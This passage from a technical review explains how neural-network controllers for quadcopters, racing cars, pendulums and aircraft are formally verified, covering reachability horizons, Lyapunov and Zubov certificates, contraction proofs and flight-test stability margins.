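### Later steps, other starts and the real machine

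Each step of the quadcopter models lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of a ten-second episode and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. Safety can decline later in the episode. Among the fixed obstacles, one baseline was safe from 99.9 per cent of starts for 50 steps but from only 84.5 per cent for 500. For the verified controllers, the only evidence about later steps comes from sampled runs, which have the usual limits of testing by sample. Wu's team acknowledges that its guarantee is clearly weaker than a proof with no time limit.

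The proof also covers only flights that begin within the starting region. In three dimensions, this region is 1 metre long and 0.2 metres across in the other two directions. All starting angles must be within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of zero, and the speeds must be similarly close to zero. The proof doesn't cover a quadcopter that starts with a tilt of 5 degrees, even if its position is in the middle of the region.

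The third gap is the difference between the learned model and the machine. The network that stands in for the planar quadcopter has two layers of six neurons, and the proof includes no allowance for its errors. Suppose the model's prediction is wrong by at most *δ* at each step, and that the closed loop multiplies an existing difference by at most *L*. The total difference *E* then obeys

$$E_{k+1} \le L\,E_k + \delta$$

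For example, if *δ* were 1 millimetre, the limit after 50 steps would be about 10 millimetres for an *L* of 0.9, 50 millimetres for an *L* of 1, and 1.16 metres for an *L* of 1.1. The last of these is longer than the whole starting region. An engineer who knows *δ* can enlarge every box to allow for it, but larger boxes shorten the horizon that the verifier can prove.

The verifier checks the state only at the end of each step. Some of the obstacles are 0.1 metres thick, so a quadcopter moving at 5 metres per second could pass through one between two checks. At lower speeds it could still clip a corner. Continuous-time verifiers also enclose the motion between steps.

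### Joining short proofs together

A sequence of short proofs can cover a long task if each one ends where the next begins. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a simulation of the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The car uses laser distance measurements to steer along a track between walls 1.5 metres apart. Every track is made up of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees.

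Each kind of segment has a pre-region, the set of states in which the car may enter it, and a post-region, the set of states in which the car may leave it.

- From every state in the pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without touching a wall.
- Every state in a post-region is also in the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

Together these ensure that the car is safe on any sequence of the five segments, however long, because the second part ensures that the first applies again at every join. Straights can also be any length, so the team needed an extra argument for them. They proved that although the car may drift slightly out of a narrow target region, it returns within a limited number of steps and stays within wider safe limits until then.

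Splitting the task also helped with learning. The team trained single networks of several sizes on one complete track, but none finished a lap safely. Instead, they trained one controller for 90-degree turns and straights, and another for 120-degree turns. A third component, also made of neural networks, recognises the type of segment from laser measurements. It sometimes makes mistakes when a turn is far away, so the proof covers the whole system, including those mistakes.

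The proof covers an unlimited distance, but only from a very small starting region. The pre-region that the program found is 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, with a range of headings of about a third of a degree and a speed of exactly 2.4 metres per second. Its length is roughly the distance the car travels between two controller decisions. If something knocked the car 10 centimetres sideways at a join, the proof would no longer apply.

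Even with such small regions, the verification took a lot of computing time. The team cut the starting region for each turn into 1,000 pieces, and a piece took on average between 5.8 and 12.2 hours, depending on the turn. The four turns add up to about 36,500 hours, or 19 days with 80 pieces running at once. Only about half an hour per piece was spent on the neural networks. Much of the difficulty came from the laser, because the verifier has to follow both cases when a ray might hit either of two walls.

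The joins test whether a task can move from one stage to the next. A stage passes only if every state it can end in is an allowed starting state for the next stage. But the proof relies on exact simulated laser distances, and real sensors have errors.

### Working backwards from failure with uncertain measurements

A measurement error makes the controller respond to the wrong state. In the earlier example, if the measurement is off by *e*, *x* becomes *x* − 0.5(*x* + *e*). The state shrinks towards zero when measurement is perfect, but errors of up to 0.2 in the worst direction can keep it at 0.2 for ever.

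Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, included such errors in the proof. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the failures and calculates backwards in time, instead of pushing the starting states forward. Let *l*(*x*) be the distance from state *x* to the nearest failure, with zero or a negative number for a failure itself. In a version with separate time steps, the calculation is

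$$V_T(x) = l(x), \qquad V_t(x) = \min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \min_{e} V_{t+1}(x'_e)\Big\}$$

where *x′ₑ* is the next state if the measurement error is *e*. The result *V*₀(*x*) is the smallest distance to failure that the worst sequence of errors can bring about by time *T*. A positive value proves that the start is safe for that long, and its size is a margin. The actual method solves a continuous-time version of this equation on a grid of states. *BaRC* also calculated backwards, but from a goal, and asked whether any control could reach it. Here the controller is fixed and only the errors vary.

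One of the team's examples was a taxiing aircraft that must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The team used the network's errors on a set of simulated images to test how large a share of them the proof could allow for. The starting state was provably safe over 20 seconds when the error limits covered 99.68 per cent of these errors. It was not provably safe when the limits covered 99.7 per cent, but it was with a controller that had different steering settings.

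The error is within the limits for 99.68 per cent of single images, but a run uses many images. In 20 independent images, there would be a 6 per cent chance of at least one error outside the limits. Such an error would not necessarily make the aircraft leave the runway, but the proof would no longer cover that run. Images from another airport or taken in different weather could also produce errors that did not occur with the test images.

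The second example was a rover that navigates by camera in the dark, with its position estimate growing less certain until it switches on its headlights. The team calculated how long the rover could drive safely without headlights from each state, and used this to decide when to switch them on. They also estimated the unsafe region of the rover's original controller from 10,000 random runs per grid state. The estimate stabilised after a tenth of the runs but still missed many unsafe states, because random errors seldom combine in the worst way.

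On a simplified rover task, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, an established tool that computes each step's set of possible states from the previous step's set. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds, because its over-estimates compounded. Their grid avoids this compounding, but each added variable multiplies its size, and the same growth rules out testing every start. The main rover calculation used 100 values for each of three state variables and for time, or 100 million points.

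### Deciding when to lengthen the horizon

Other recent methods also lengthen the horizon in stages, but many do so on a schedule. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) moves to a longer verified horizon after a series of training rounds. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, lengthen the horizon on a fixed schedule while shrinking the uncertainty in the starting state towards its intended size. They do this because training over a long horizon from the beginning can produce enormous reachable sets, which make the updates unstable.

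Some methods that replace the Hamilton-Jacobi grid with a neural network to handle more variables set stricter conditions for extending the horizon. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) extends it only when the largest training loss in the current batch is below a threshold. A low average loss would not be enough, because the network could still be badly wrong in one part of the state space. A separate certification phase then checks the finished network.

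*Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) uses a similar gate for a spacecraft docking problem with 13 variables. Training pauses at equally spaced horizons, and the program compares the network's values with a planning algorithm's estimates for states kept out of training. If the error is too large, training continues at the same horizon. The check matters because each longer horizon builds on the shorter ones, so an early error carries into later training. It covers only a sample of states, so passing it does not prove that the network's values are accurate for all states.

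*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also works backwards in stages. It draws 40 per cent of its training states from near the current boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a small error can misclassify a state.

### The present scale of the tools

The size of problem a verifier can handle depends on much more than the number of variables. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems with neural-network controllers. One tool, CORA, proved 14 of its 23 test cases, found violations in seven and could not decide two.

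CORA took 33 seconds to verify a quadcopter with twelve variables over five seconds of flight. The starting positions and velocities could each vary by 0.4 either way, but all the angles and rotation rates began at exactly zero. CORA could not verify a docking spacecraft with only four variables. The simulated runs looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the reachable set "explodes" over the required 40 seconds. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after the team reduced the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent of its intended size, which left 2.6 per cent of the original region.

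Shen and Chou calculated reachable sets for six linked quadcopters with 72 variables in total. The calculation covered 100 steps, or two seconds, and took about 0.2 seconds on a graphics card. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. Longer horizons were much harder, even for one quadcopter. In their longest continuous-time test of a neural controller, 42 per cent of the calculations ended with an infinitely large set, and splitting the starting angles reduced this to 24 per cent. For a learned model of the motion, they suggest adding measured limits on the model's error to the reachable sets.

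How a controller was trained can also determine whether it is practical to verify. In one benchmark, two controllers of the same size each drive a robot around an obstacle to a goal. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the controller trained the usual way, on single states, but verified the one trained on sets of states in 2.3 seconds.

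## Controllers verified over a growing region of states

Lyapunov's method gives a proof that holds for all later time, whereas a proof that a quadcopter stays safe for 50 time steps doesn't cover the 51st. The method uses a quantity that falls along every path of the closed loop, much as a marble loses energy while it settles at the bottom of a bowl. The engineer can then try to widen the region of starting states instead of extending the number of time steps. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller and such a quantity together, while repeatedly enlarging the box of states used in training.

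### How a falling quantity proves convergence

A Lyapunov function *V* gives every state a number. The number is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls as the closed loop runs. If the state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*), the conditions are

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad \dot V(x) = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) < 0$$

where *x*\* is the target, V̇ is the rate at which *V* changes, and the last two conditions apply to every state except the target.

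A level set here means all the states where *V* is at most some number *c*.

Suppose *V* falls at every state except the target in a bounded level set, where *V* is at most *c*. A path can leave the set only if *V* rises above *c*. Since *V* never rises within the set, no path leaves it, so the set is forward invariant.

Suppose that *V* levelled off at some value *v* above zero. The path would then stay forever among states where *V* lies between *v* and *c*. This zone doesn't contain the target, so *V* falls everywhere in it at a rate of at least some *r* > 0. After at most (*c* − *v*)/*r* seconds, *V* would drop below *v*, which is a contradiction. *V* must therefore fall to zero, a value it has only at the target.

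This argument doesn't depend on test runs, so it also applies to untested states. It requires *V* to fall at each of the infinitely many states in the level set, which no finite sample can establish. The level set must also lie inside the box of states that the verifier checked. Otherwise, a path could leave the box and reach states where *V* rises.

### An example with a known region

*Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses a system with a single state variable:

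$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + x^3$$

The state doesn't move at −1, 0 or 1. Between −1 and 1 it moves towards 0, and outside that range it moves away forever. The region of attraction is therefore the interval from −1 to 1, excluding the endpoints.

For *V* = *x*², the rate of change is 2*x*(−*x* + *x*³) = −2*x*²(1 − *x*²), which is negative everywhere in that interval except at 0. Every trajectory that starts in the level set *x*² ≤ 0.64, between −0.8 and 0.8, therefore converges to 0. As *x* moves from 0.8 to 0.1, *V* falls by 0.63 at no less than 0.0198 per second, so this takes at most 32 seconds, compared with an actual time of 2.6 seconds.

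An ordinary Lyapunov function may prove only part of the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem identifies all of it. It requires a function *W* that is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approaches 1 at the region's edge, and satisfies

$$\nabla W(x)\cdot f(x) = -\Psi(x)\,\big(1 - W(x)\big)$$

Here Ψ is a function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. In the example, *W* = *x*² works with Ψ = 2*x*². Both sides then equal −2*x*²(1 − *x*²), and *W* reaches 1 exactly at −1 and 1.

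This *W* comes from adding up the squared distance from the target over a whole run. The total is −½ ln(1 − *x*²), which is 0.83 for a start at 0.9, 3.1 for a start at 0.999, and grows without limit as the start approaches 1. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) explains that any finite level of such a total leaves out part of the region. Zubov's function compresses the infinite range to between 0 and 1, so the edge of the region has a definite value.

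### Choosing the training box

A program that learns *V* must draw its training states from a box. With a box from −0.8 to 0.8, the largest level set that fits is the box itself, so the proof leaves out a fifth of the true region, even though the same function would work almost up to 1. The loss grows with the number of variables, and a box that covers 80 per cent of the width in each of six directions covers only 26 per cent of the volume.

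A box from −2 to 2 causes the opposite problem, because half of it lies outside the region of attraction. At *x* = 1 the state doesn't move, so no function can decrease there, and from 1.5 the state moves away from the target. Training *V* to decrease throughout the box therefore can't succeed, and adjusting *V* at states outside the region of attraction may make it worse elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues eased this problem by requiring *V* to decrease only inside the level set, and by letting the set touch the sides of the box. Li and colleagues argue that the engineer still has to guess a suitable box, and their method finds one during training.

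### Stage one: estimating and enlarging the region

The method trains two networks, one for the controller and one for *V*. The controller's last layer keeps its output within the actuator limits and ensures that, at the target, the output is exactly what the machine needs to stay at rest. The network for *V* has an output between 0 and 1, as in Zubov's theorem.

The program draws some of its training states from inside the current estimate of the region, where *V* is below a level close to 1, and others from outside, where *V* is almost 1. Training only on outside states could shrink the estimate towards the target, and training only on inside states would do nothing to enlarge it. With many variables, random sampling rarely provides this mixture. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the final box, so nearly all random states would have fallen outside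 it. The program instead starts from random states and moves them step by step until *V* has the desired value.

The ideal value of *V* at a state depends on the entire run from there, but simulating every run to its end would be slow. The program simulates only a short time *T* and uses the network's own value at the end to stand for the rest:

$$V(x) \approx \tanh\!\Big(a\int_0^T \|x(t)\|^p\,dt + \tanh^{-1} V\big(x(T)\big)\Big)$$

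The integral adds up the *p*-th power of the distance from the target, and *a* is a scaling constant. About 50 simulated one-millisecond steps are often enough. Meanwhile, the controller learns to choose actions that make *V* fall faster.

At regular intervals, the program runs the controller from states inside the current estimate and keeps the runs that converge. The new training box is the smallest one that contains these runs, enlarged by a fixed factor. It has to contain each run in full because a machine can move away from the target before it returns.

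In the one-variable example, every run that converges moves straight towards 0, so only the enlargement factor makes the box grow. Suppose the factor is 1.2, the first box reaches 0.4, and the estimate grows as fast as the box. After six enlargements the box reaches 1.19. Runs that start beyond 1 never converge, so the box can't grow past 1.2, and training covers the whole region plus a small strip outside it.

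For a pendulum with a motor just strong enough to lift it from horizontal, the box grew from ±1 radian and ±2 radians per second around upright to ±27.6 radians and ±69.6 radians per second. An angle of 27.6 radians is more than four full turns, and in the model a full turn does not return the pendulum to its original state. Some of the added volume therefore consists of states in which the pendulum is spinning fast and must unwind several turns.

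A run only has to converge in simulation for the program to use it to widen the box. The program doesn't prove anything until after training.

### Stage two: training on counterexamples

After the first stage, almost every run from inside the estimate reaches the target, but *V* may still rise at a few states. The second stage searches for these states. For each candidate it calculates

$$L(x) = \min\big(\dot V(x),\; V(x) - c',\; c - V(x)\big)$$

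where *c′* is a low level near the target and *c* is the level at the edge of the estimate. *L* is positive only if *V* rises at a state between the two levels. If *V* is 0.4 and rising at 0.02 per second, and the levels are 0.01 and 0.99, then *L* is 0.02 and the state is a counterexample. The search changes the state in small steps that increase *L*, a technique called projected gradient descent.

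The program stores the worst counterexamples and retrains both networks on them. It also penalises changes to *V* at the target and at the sides of the box, so that the repairs don't alter the whole region. Training ends when the search finds no counterexamples for a set number of rounds.

A counterexample to the proof may come from a fault in *V* rather than in the controller, since the machine may still converge from a state where *V* briefly rises. Retraining can repair either network.

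### Proof by splitting boxes

Li's team then froze both networks and tried to prove that *V* falls throughout the band between a lower level *c*₁ and an upper level *c*₂. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which uses CROWN's linear bounds to calculate an upper bound on V̇ over a box of states. If the bound is negative, *V* falls everywhere in the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half.

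The one-variable example shows how this works, using the cruder method of bounding −2*x*² and 2*x*⁴ separately.

| Range of *x* | Upper bound on V̇ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.81 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.02 | proved |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.33 | split |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.16 | proved |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.03 | split |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | −0.24 | proved |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | −0.13 | proved |

Four small boxes together prove the whole range. Boxes close to 1 have to be much smaller, because *V* hardly falls there.

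For a network, V̇ contains the slopes of *V*, which the verifier previously could not bound tightly. Li's team added new bounds for these slopes and changed how the verifier chooses the two levels. Earlier methods picked a level, ran the whole proof, and repeated it with another level. The new method starts with a wide band, and when it finds a counterexample, it moves the nearer level just far enough to exclude that state. Because the band only shrinks, boxes that the verifier has already proved remain valid.

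On systems with two variables, α,β-CROWN finished in 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal, a solver often used in earlier work on continuous-time systems, took between 114 seconds and nearly 11 hours. The cart-pole has only two more variables, but the proof took α,β-CROWN about 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer.

### The regions and how far the proofs reached

The table compares the average size of the new regions with the best average from three earlier methods. The units combine those of all the state variables, so sizes cannot be compared across systems.

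| System | Variables | Best earlier region | New region | Ratio | Strongest complete check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | proof |
| Mass pushed along a line | 2 | 130.3 | 302.5 | 2.3 | proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | 6.0 | proof |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | 306.3 | 1,169.2 | 3.8 | proof |
| Vehicle following a path, more steering | 2 | 24.1 | 122.0 | 5.1 | proof |
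| Vehicle following a path, less steering | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 | proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306.1 | 330 | proof |
| Vertical take-off aircraft in a plane | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383 | counterexample search |
| Quadcopter in a plane | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | 149,000 | counterexample search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 | – | counterexample search |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | – | sampled runs |

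The paper's abstract describes the regions as 5 to 150,000 times larger than the baselines, but on three of the two-variable systems the ratio is between 2.3 and 3.8. The largest ratio is for a six-dimensional region, where 150,000 times the volume corresponds to only about 7.3 times the width in each direction.

The very large ratio also comes from a region that nobody has formally verified. For the three six-variable systems, the team relied on a strong search that found no counterexample. They obtained one formal result, for the planar quadcopter, with a proof that took 58 hours. It covered a very thin band around *V* = 0.2 and showed that a path starting inside that level can't leave. It doesn't show that the quadcopter reaches the target, and the set inside that level is smaller than the full region, whose upper level was 0.89 in the team's reported example.

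On the twelve-variable quadcopter, longer searches often still found counterexamples after the second stage, but all of the more than one million runs sampled from the region converged. If the samples were independent random draws, the failure rate under the sampling distribution is below about 3 in a million with 95 per cent confidence.

Li's team also tested the method with parts left out, on the cart-pole and the planar quadcopter. No controller passed any check when random sampling replaced the inside and outside states, or when the second stage was used alone. With the first stage alone, every controller passed the test of sampled runs, but none passed the counterexample search. An advancement test based on sampled runs would have accepted these controllers even though their certificates still had errors.

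### The excluded zone and the level

The verifier can't prove that *V* keeps falling all the way to the target. In the example, on any box from 0 to *h*, the upper bound on −2*x*² is 0 and the upper bound on 2*x*⁴ is 2*h*⁴, so the bound on their sum is positive however small the box is. The network's output also isn't exactly zero at the target, which makes small violations nearby unavoidable.

Li's team therefore exclude the states where *V* is below *c*₁. They prove that every path from the larger set enters this excluded zone in finite time and stays there, but not that the machine comes to rest at the target.

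The zone took up less than 0.1 per cent of the region on every system, partly because the regions are so large. For the weaker pendulum, the zone has an area of 0.17 rad²/s. A square of that area would extend about 12 degrees either side of upright, so an engineer should check the zone's width in each variable before accepting that the pendulum ends up upright.

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) exclude a small ball around the target from the main proof and cover it with a second one. Close to the target the closed loop is nearly linear, so a simple quadratic function decreases there as long as the curvature of the motion is not too great. This local proof works only if the ball is small enough. For a magnet holding up an iron ball, they excluded a radius of 0.04 in scaled units, below the calculated limit of 0.062. They estimate the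 greatest curvature from sampled states, so part of the proof still depends on testing. The samples come from the small ball, although the argument also uses the curvature limit in a larger one. *LyZNet* (2024), a software tool for learning Zubov functions, also uses a local region of attraction from a quadratic function for verification.

On the systems with two variables, the proofs reached upper levels of 0.98 or 0.99. An engineer could leave room for a push during operation by allowing the machine to start only below a lower level. In the example, starts with *W* up to 0.64 lie within 0.8 of the target, and a proof up to *W* = 0.98 covers states within 0.99 of it. A sudden push of 0.19 would still leave the state inside the proved region.

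The engineer has to convert the levels back into angles, speeds or metres to know how large the margin is, because the level of a given state depends on which Zubov function is used. For example, *x*²/(2 − *x*²) is another valid Zubov function for the same system, and its value at *x* = 0.8 is 0.47 instead of 0.64.

### The required rate of decrease

A proof that *V* falls by any amount allows very slow convergence. Hu and colleagues instead require

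$$\dot V(x) \le -\varepsilon\,\|x\|^2$$

with *ε* set to 0.01 in their examples. In the one-variable system with *V* = *x*², this condition holds as long as *x*² is at most 1 − *ε*/2.

| *ε* | Starts covered | Longest time for *V* to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | within 0.997 of the target | 69 seconds |
| 0.5 | within 0.866 | 1.4 seconds |
| 1 | within 0.707 | 0.7 seconds |

A stricter rate guarantees faster recovery, but from a smaller region. Hu and colleagues say that a large *ε* also pushes the controller towards forceful actions during training and can make learning unstable. A very small *ε* can fall below the solver's numerical precision.

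### The disturbance a proof can tolerate

If an outside push *d* adds to the motion in the example, *V* still falls wherever |*d*| < |*x*|(1 − *x*²). This limit is 0.288 at the edge of the set from −0.8 to 0.8, so no smaller push can drive the state out of that set. At the edge of the set from −0.99 to 0.99, the limit is 0.02. The larger proved region therefore tolerates only much weaker pushes, so a region's size alone is a poor measure of safety.

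With a steady push of 0.2, a state that starts in the smaller set settles near 0.21 and never reaches 0. Instead of convergence to 0, the guarantee under a persistent push therefore has to be that the state stays in the region and that its deviations stay in proportion to the push.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, proved both properties for a pendulum. Its motor could supply 0.75 newton metres, and an unknown torque of up to a tenth of that could act at every moment. The first condition requires that, from every state in the set and for every permitted disturbance, the next state is also in the set. The second uses a storage function, which plays the role of *V* but may rise when a disturbance adds energy. It implies

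$$\sum_k \|e_k\|^2 \le V(x_0) + \gamma^2 \sum_k d_k^2$$

where *e* contains the pendulum's angle and speed and *γ* is 100. This bound is loose. Over a long run with the greatest permitted disturbance, it allows a typical deviation of 7.5, counting radians and radians per second together. The proof that the pendulum stays in the region is probably more useful.

They compared four ways of certifying a region, measured in radians times radians per second.

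| Method | Certified area | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Older method with matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and same storage function | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Storage function retrained | 10.8 | 36 minutes |
| Controller and storage function retrained | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

In a second experiment, the delivered torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 per cent, in any pattern over time. This includes a motor that is always too weak or too strong by up to a quarter, and tolerance of such an error is a form of the gain margin used for aircraft. The certified area was 8.1 after training.

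The proved area for Li's weaker pendulum, which had about the same motor strength relative to its weight, was 1,169. That proof assumed no disturbance, but the controllers and training also differed, so the disturbance alone can't account for the gap.

Junnarkar and colleagues also make widening conditional, growing the training box only after the search has found no violation for several rounds in a row. The program then simulates runs from a somewhat larger box, keeps those that converge, and limits how much the training box can grow at once. Training ends when the box stops growing. The search can miss violations, so the final proof covered a slightly smaller area than the search had passed, 12.5 compared with 13.1.

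### Contraction certificates

A contraction certificate proves that any two paths of the closed loop get closer together, rather than that each one approaches a fixed target. This suits a machine that has to follow a moving reference, because its actual path then converges to the planned one.

Whether two paths get closer can depend on how we measure distance. In the one-variable example, a state at 0.8 moves towards 0 at 0.288 per second and a state at 0.9 moves at only 0.171, so the gap between them grows at first. With ordinary distance, contraction holds only within 0.577 of the target. If the distance scale stretches towards the edges in proportion to 1/(1 − *x*²)^(3/2), every pair of paths between −1 and 1 gets closer from the start. Programs therefore train the controller together with a network that represents the distance scale, called a metric.

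*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) used this method to widen a proved region. Davydov trained a pendulum controller over a box of states, initially those within 1.8 degrees of upright and 0.05 radians per second of rest. The program divided the box into 256 or more parts and bounded the contraction condition over each. The training loss was zero only if the condition held in every part. Each time the loss reached zero, the box grew by 1.8 degrees and 0.06 radians per second. After 20,000 rounds of training, it reached 160 degrees and 5.33 radians per second.

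The program widens the current box only after it has a proof for the whole box, which is a much stricter test than a success rate. The motor was strong, however, with four times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) applies the same idea to a quadcopter with ten state variables. The region grew in a hundred equal steps, each taken after the loss reached zero. The final box allowed positions within 10 metres, velocities within 5 metres per second and tilts within 22.5 degrees. Training took under 11 minutes and produced both the controller and the proof. It was this fast partly because one result reduced the number of extreme cases to check in each part of the region from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and partly because a rearranged formula gave the verifier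 tighter bounds.

The proof took far less time than the 58 hours for the planar quadcopter, but it doesn't show that the box is forward invariant. Contraction applies only while both paths, and the shortest connection between them, stay in the box. In simulation, some runs started in the box and left it, although the controller brought them back.

To guarantee convergence, an engineer must find a tube around the planned path that fits inside the box. The simplest method in the paper uses bounds on how much the metric can stretch distances. For a quadcopter hovering at the centre of the box, the nearest edge is at 22.5 degrees of tilt, or 0.39 radians. The method divides this by the square root of 50, which gives 0.056. In a box 20 metres wide, it therefore guarantees convergence only from a position error of up to about 5.6 centimetres, or a tilt error of up to about 3 degrees, if everything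 else is exact. A more exact calculation might find a larger tube, but requires a difficult search for shortest connections. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave forward invariance and actuator limits to future work.

### Conservative proofs and imperfect models

For the pendulum, checking the same controller and storage function with a better verifier enlarged the certified area by a factor of 51, so most of the earlier limitation came from the method of proof. This partly answers the common objection that certificates cover too little to be useful. Davydov acknowledges that his bounds are also conservative, and tightens them by dividing the box into smaller parts. With enough parts, the interval bounds come as close as desired to the true values, although his test can still reject a valid controller because of another simplification.

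Every method here is still somewhat conservative. Hu and colleagues found that their *V* decreased over a larger set than any level set inside the box, and they conclude that the true region of attraction was larger than the proved one. Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest that this conservatism may explain why their quadcopter recovered from outside the verified box. For six or more variables, it is often still unclear whether a proof failed because the bounds were loose or because the controller was unsafe.

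A mistake in the setup does more harm than conservatism. Li's team examined two earlier methods for continuous-time systems and found that neither properly ensured that the machine could rest at the target. For a mass pushed along a line, one published controller applied a force of 0.37 at the target, where it should have applied none. That force would move the mass away, so a proof that it converges to the target can't be valid.

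The second objection is that a proof covers only the equations it uses. Hu and colleagues address this by proving convergence for every model that fits the measurements. They assume that the machine's motion is a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients, and that the total measurement error has a known limit. The data and this limit define a range of possible coefficients, and *V* must fall for all of them.

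In the one-variable example, suppose the data show only that the motion is −*ax* + *x*³ with *a* between 0.9 and 1.1. The region of attraction extends to √*a*, so a proof that holds for every possible *a* can cover states only up to √0.9, or about 0.949, instead of 1. More accurate data would narrow the range of *a* and enlarge the region that can be verified.

This covers errors in the coefficients but not a missing function. If air drag affects the machine but isn't in the list of functions, the true system may lie outside the range. The measurements also describe the machine only as it was during the experiment, so later changes, such as motor wear, need a separate allowance.

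The continuous-time proofs also assume that the controller reacts instantly, with no delay between measurement and action. Junnarkar and colleagues' proof uses 10-millisecond steps, which account for some of this delay, but covering a longer delay would require extra state variables.

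## Aircraft controllers tested stage by stage

Test pilots first fly a new aircraft at a moderate speed and a safe height, while engineers compare its measured response with their prediction. If the two agree and the margins are large enough, the next flight may go slightly faster or higher. Engineers call this procedure build-up, and the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres permitted so far is the flight envelope.

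Comparing test results with predictions can give a warning that a pass or fail result would miss. In an example with invented figures, the aircraft's damping ratio, which measures how quickly its oscillations die out, must be at least 0.2.

| Speed | Predicted damping | Measured damping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 120 m/s | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 140 m/s | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
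| 160 m/s | 0.28 | not yet flown | – |

The aircraft passes at all three speeds, but the difference is growing. If it reached 0.16 at the next speed, the damping there would be 0.12, well below the limit. The engineers should therefore correct their model before anyone flies at 160 metres per second. A curriculum that advanced on success rate would continue to the next speed, because the aircraft had passed all three stages.

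In build-up, the controller normally stays the same from one test point to the next, so the earlier results still apply. If the engineers change its software, they have to decide which earlier points to fly again.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

Three of the margins engineers check before widening the envelope describe how much the control loop can change before its oscillations start to grow. The loop gain at a given frequency is the factor by which an oscillation grows or shrinks in one trip around the loop, from measurement to control action to motion and back. The gain margin is the factor by which this gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers usually give it in decibels, and 6 decibels is a factor of two.

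The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where its gain is exactly 1, called the crossover frequency. It is an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle of the oscillation. Dividing the phase margin *φ* (in radians) by the crossover frequency *ω* (in radians per second) gives the delay margin, the extra delay in seconds that the loop can tolerate:

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\varphi}{\omega}$$

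If the gain is 1 at several frequencies, the smallest result counts.

Aircraft are usually required to have a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45 degrees, as set out in the US military specification for flight control systems, MIL-DTL-9490, and the related industry standard SAE AS94900. The aircraft must remain stable when the gain is halved as well as when it is doubled, because an aircraft that is unstable without its controller can also become unstable when the controller reacts too weakly. The standard sets different margins for very slow motions, structural vibrations and speeds beyond the normal operating range.

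Flying faster can use up the gain margin by itself. The force from a control surface grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so flying 41 per cent faster at the same altitude about doubles it. If the controller doesn't allow for speed, the loop gain also doubles, which uses up a margin of 6 decibels.

### The margins of a neural controller

An engineer can read the gains of a simple conventional controller directly. A neural network's equivalent gains are the slopes of its output with respect to its inputs. These slopes vary from state to state, so an engineer has to calculate them at a particular trim point, a steady condition such as level flight at constant speed.

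1. Find a state in which the forces balance while the network controls the aircraft.
2. Calculate how small changes in the state and the controls would alter the motion from there. This gives a linear model with matrices *A* and *B*.
3. Differentiate the network's output with respect to its inputs at the same point. The result is a matrix of slopes, which replaces the network for small deviations.
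4. Add the lag of the actuators and sensors and the delay of the computer.
5. Break the loop at one actuator, calculate the gain and lag over a range of frequencies, and read off the margins. Repeat this for every actuator and every trim point.

A machine with one state variable shows why a single trim point is not enough. Its motion is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u + d$$

where *u* is the control action and *d* is a constant disturbance, such as a steady wind. This machine is an integrator, because *x* adds up everything that acts on it. Suppose the network's output is −2*x* while *x* is within 0.5 of zero, and that its slope is three times as steep farther out.

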